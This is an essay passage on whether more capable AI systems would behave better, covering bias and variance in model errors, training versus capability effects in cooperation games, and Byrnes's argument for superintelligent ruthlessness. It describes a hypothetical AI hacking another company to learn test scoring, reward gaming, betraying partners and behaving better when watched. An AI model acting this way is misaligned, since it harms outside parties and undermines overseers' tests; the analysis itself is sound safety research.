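A clock that is always ten minutes fast is wrong in a consistent way. A clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow is wrong unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of clock AI models resemble when they fail. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

*Bias* measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The team calls the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. If capable models fail mostly through bias, a superintelligence might steadily pursue the wrong goal, like the paperclip maximizer. If they fail mostly through variance, its failures might be erratic, like accidents at a badly run chemical plant.

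Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones.

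In a simpler experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to stay on course. This is some evidence against the idea that a larger mind would pursue one wrong goal with perfect skill.

However, a model can improve even when variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model's squared bias is 8 and its variance is 2, so variance makes up 20 percent of its error. If a larger model's squared bias and variance are both 1, variance makes up 50 percent of its error, but its total error is a fifth of the small model's and its variance is half. The team also found that averaging several attempts reduces variance. This works for exam questions, but not for actions that a machine can't undo,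 such as draining a reservoir.

These results fit with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more consistent preferences. Their models chose between two short descriptions, which is an easy task, and larger models became more consistent on easy tasks. A person may likewise have firm opinions about how to run a restaurant and still run one chaotically.

Neither kind of failure is benevolent, since an accident at a chemical plant can poison a town even though nobody intended it. Hägele and colleagues also warn that their tasks had clear right answers. They expect bias to become the main problem if developers reward a system for the wrong thing, because a more capable system will pursue the wrong thing more reliably.

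Suppose a company tests how well an AI system can hack, and the system breaks into another company's computers to find out how the test is scored. It might do this without any ill will toward that company. But if it did the same thing in every test, the behavior would reflect bias rather than a random slip. The boat that kept circling the same three targets showed a similar bias, but it could not act outside its game.

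A weaker system with the same inclination might fail to break in, and its conduct would look better even though its goal was no better. The same inclination can do much more harm in a stronger system, so a larger mind would have to behave better than today's models to be equally safe.

### Capability or training?

Language models learn from human writing and, as Heylighen argues, absorb human values with it. Developers then train them further to be helpful and to avoid causing harm, and they keep changing how they do this. Newer models therefore differ from older ones in their training as well as their capability. When a newer model behaves better, the cause may be how it was trained to behave rather than its greater capability.

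De Melo and colleagues say that their newer models reason before they answer, but also differ from the older ones in training data, safety training and size. When the researchers reduced the newer models' reasoning, these models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game. The researchers suggest that part of the improvement came from training.

Comparisons within a single model avoid most of this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 99 times in 100 without extended thinking and 93 times with it. GPT-4o contributed much less when it had to work through a series of steps, while o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. So more reasoning had no consistent effect. Nobody in these experiments varied a model's size or general knowledge while keeping its moral training the same, which would be a much better test of whether a larger mind is kinder.

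The same problem affects discouraging results. OpenAI's training may be why GPT-5 Nano betrays its partners, and a different company might have made an equally capable model that cooperates. The large differences between companies suggest that developers can, intentionally or not, produce models that are similarly capable but behave quite differently. The orthogonality thesis would predict this, although these experiments cover only a narrow range of minds, all of which learned from human writing.

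Dung's evidence for the thesis comes from reinforcement learning. He adds that it is less clear what final goals, if any, a system trained in some other way would have. Language models are a mixed case because they first learn to predict human writing, and most then go through reinforcement learning based partly on people's ratings. Their good conduct could come from either stage. The source matters because developers could build a superintelligence with much less training to predict human writing.

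### Byrnes's argument for ruthlessness

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made an argument of this kind in 2026. He thinks people should expect a superintelligence to be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence would have to be extremely good at choosing actions for their results.
2. A system that chooses actions only for their results will lie to people or hurt them whenever this helps, unless it also cares about people.
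3. Most humans do care, because evolution gave them social drives such as sympathy and a wish for approval. Language models act as if they care, because they learned by imitating humans.
4. Imitating humans will probably not produce a superintelligence. Whatever does produce one will have neither human drives nor the habit of imitating people who have them.

On this view, the good behavior of today's models is weak evidence of how a much larger mind would behave. The models learned that behavior by imitating people, and there is little reason to expect it from a mind that did not learn this way.

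The fourth step is the easiest to question. Developers might reach superintelligence by gradually improving language models, and the models might keep the habits they learned from people. Byrnes's supporters can answer that developers are also working hard to make these models pursue goals over long periods, and that training for results could wear those habits away. The 2025 experiments seemed to show this, since reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning and many of them gave less. In the 2026 experiments, some newer reasoning models cooperated as much as their predecessors or more. Either the training did less damage than Byrnes would expect, or the developers repaired the damage.

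Others reply that societies already contain ruthless people and mostly restrain them with laws and social pressure. But as in the repeated games, these restraints would no longer work on a mind that could evade the law or no longer needed anyone.

A mind might also fall somewhere between kind and ruthless, as most people do. Most people would return a lost wallet but wouldn't sell their house to feed strangers. If a superintelligence were like that, Byrnes would be wrong, but people might still not be safe. Plenty of ordinary people have treated others terribly once they had enough power over them, and ordinary people also eat animals from factory farms.

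Language models have not yet had much power over anyone. Their developers watch them, retrain them and can switch them off, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better because of it. It is a good sign when a model cooperates in the last round of a game, after its partner has lost the chance to retaliate. But the model gives up only a few points by doing so, and its developers can still read the transcript and respond to what it did.
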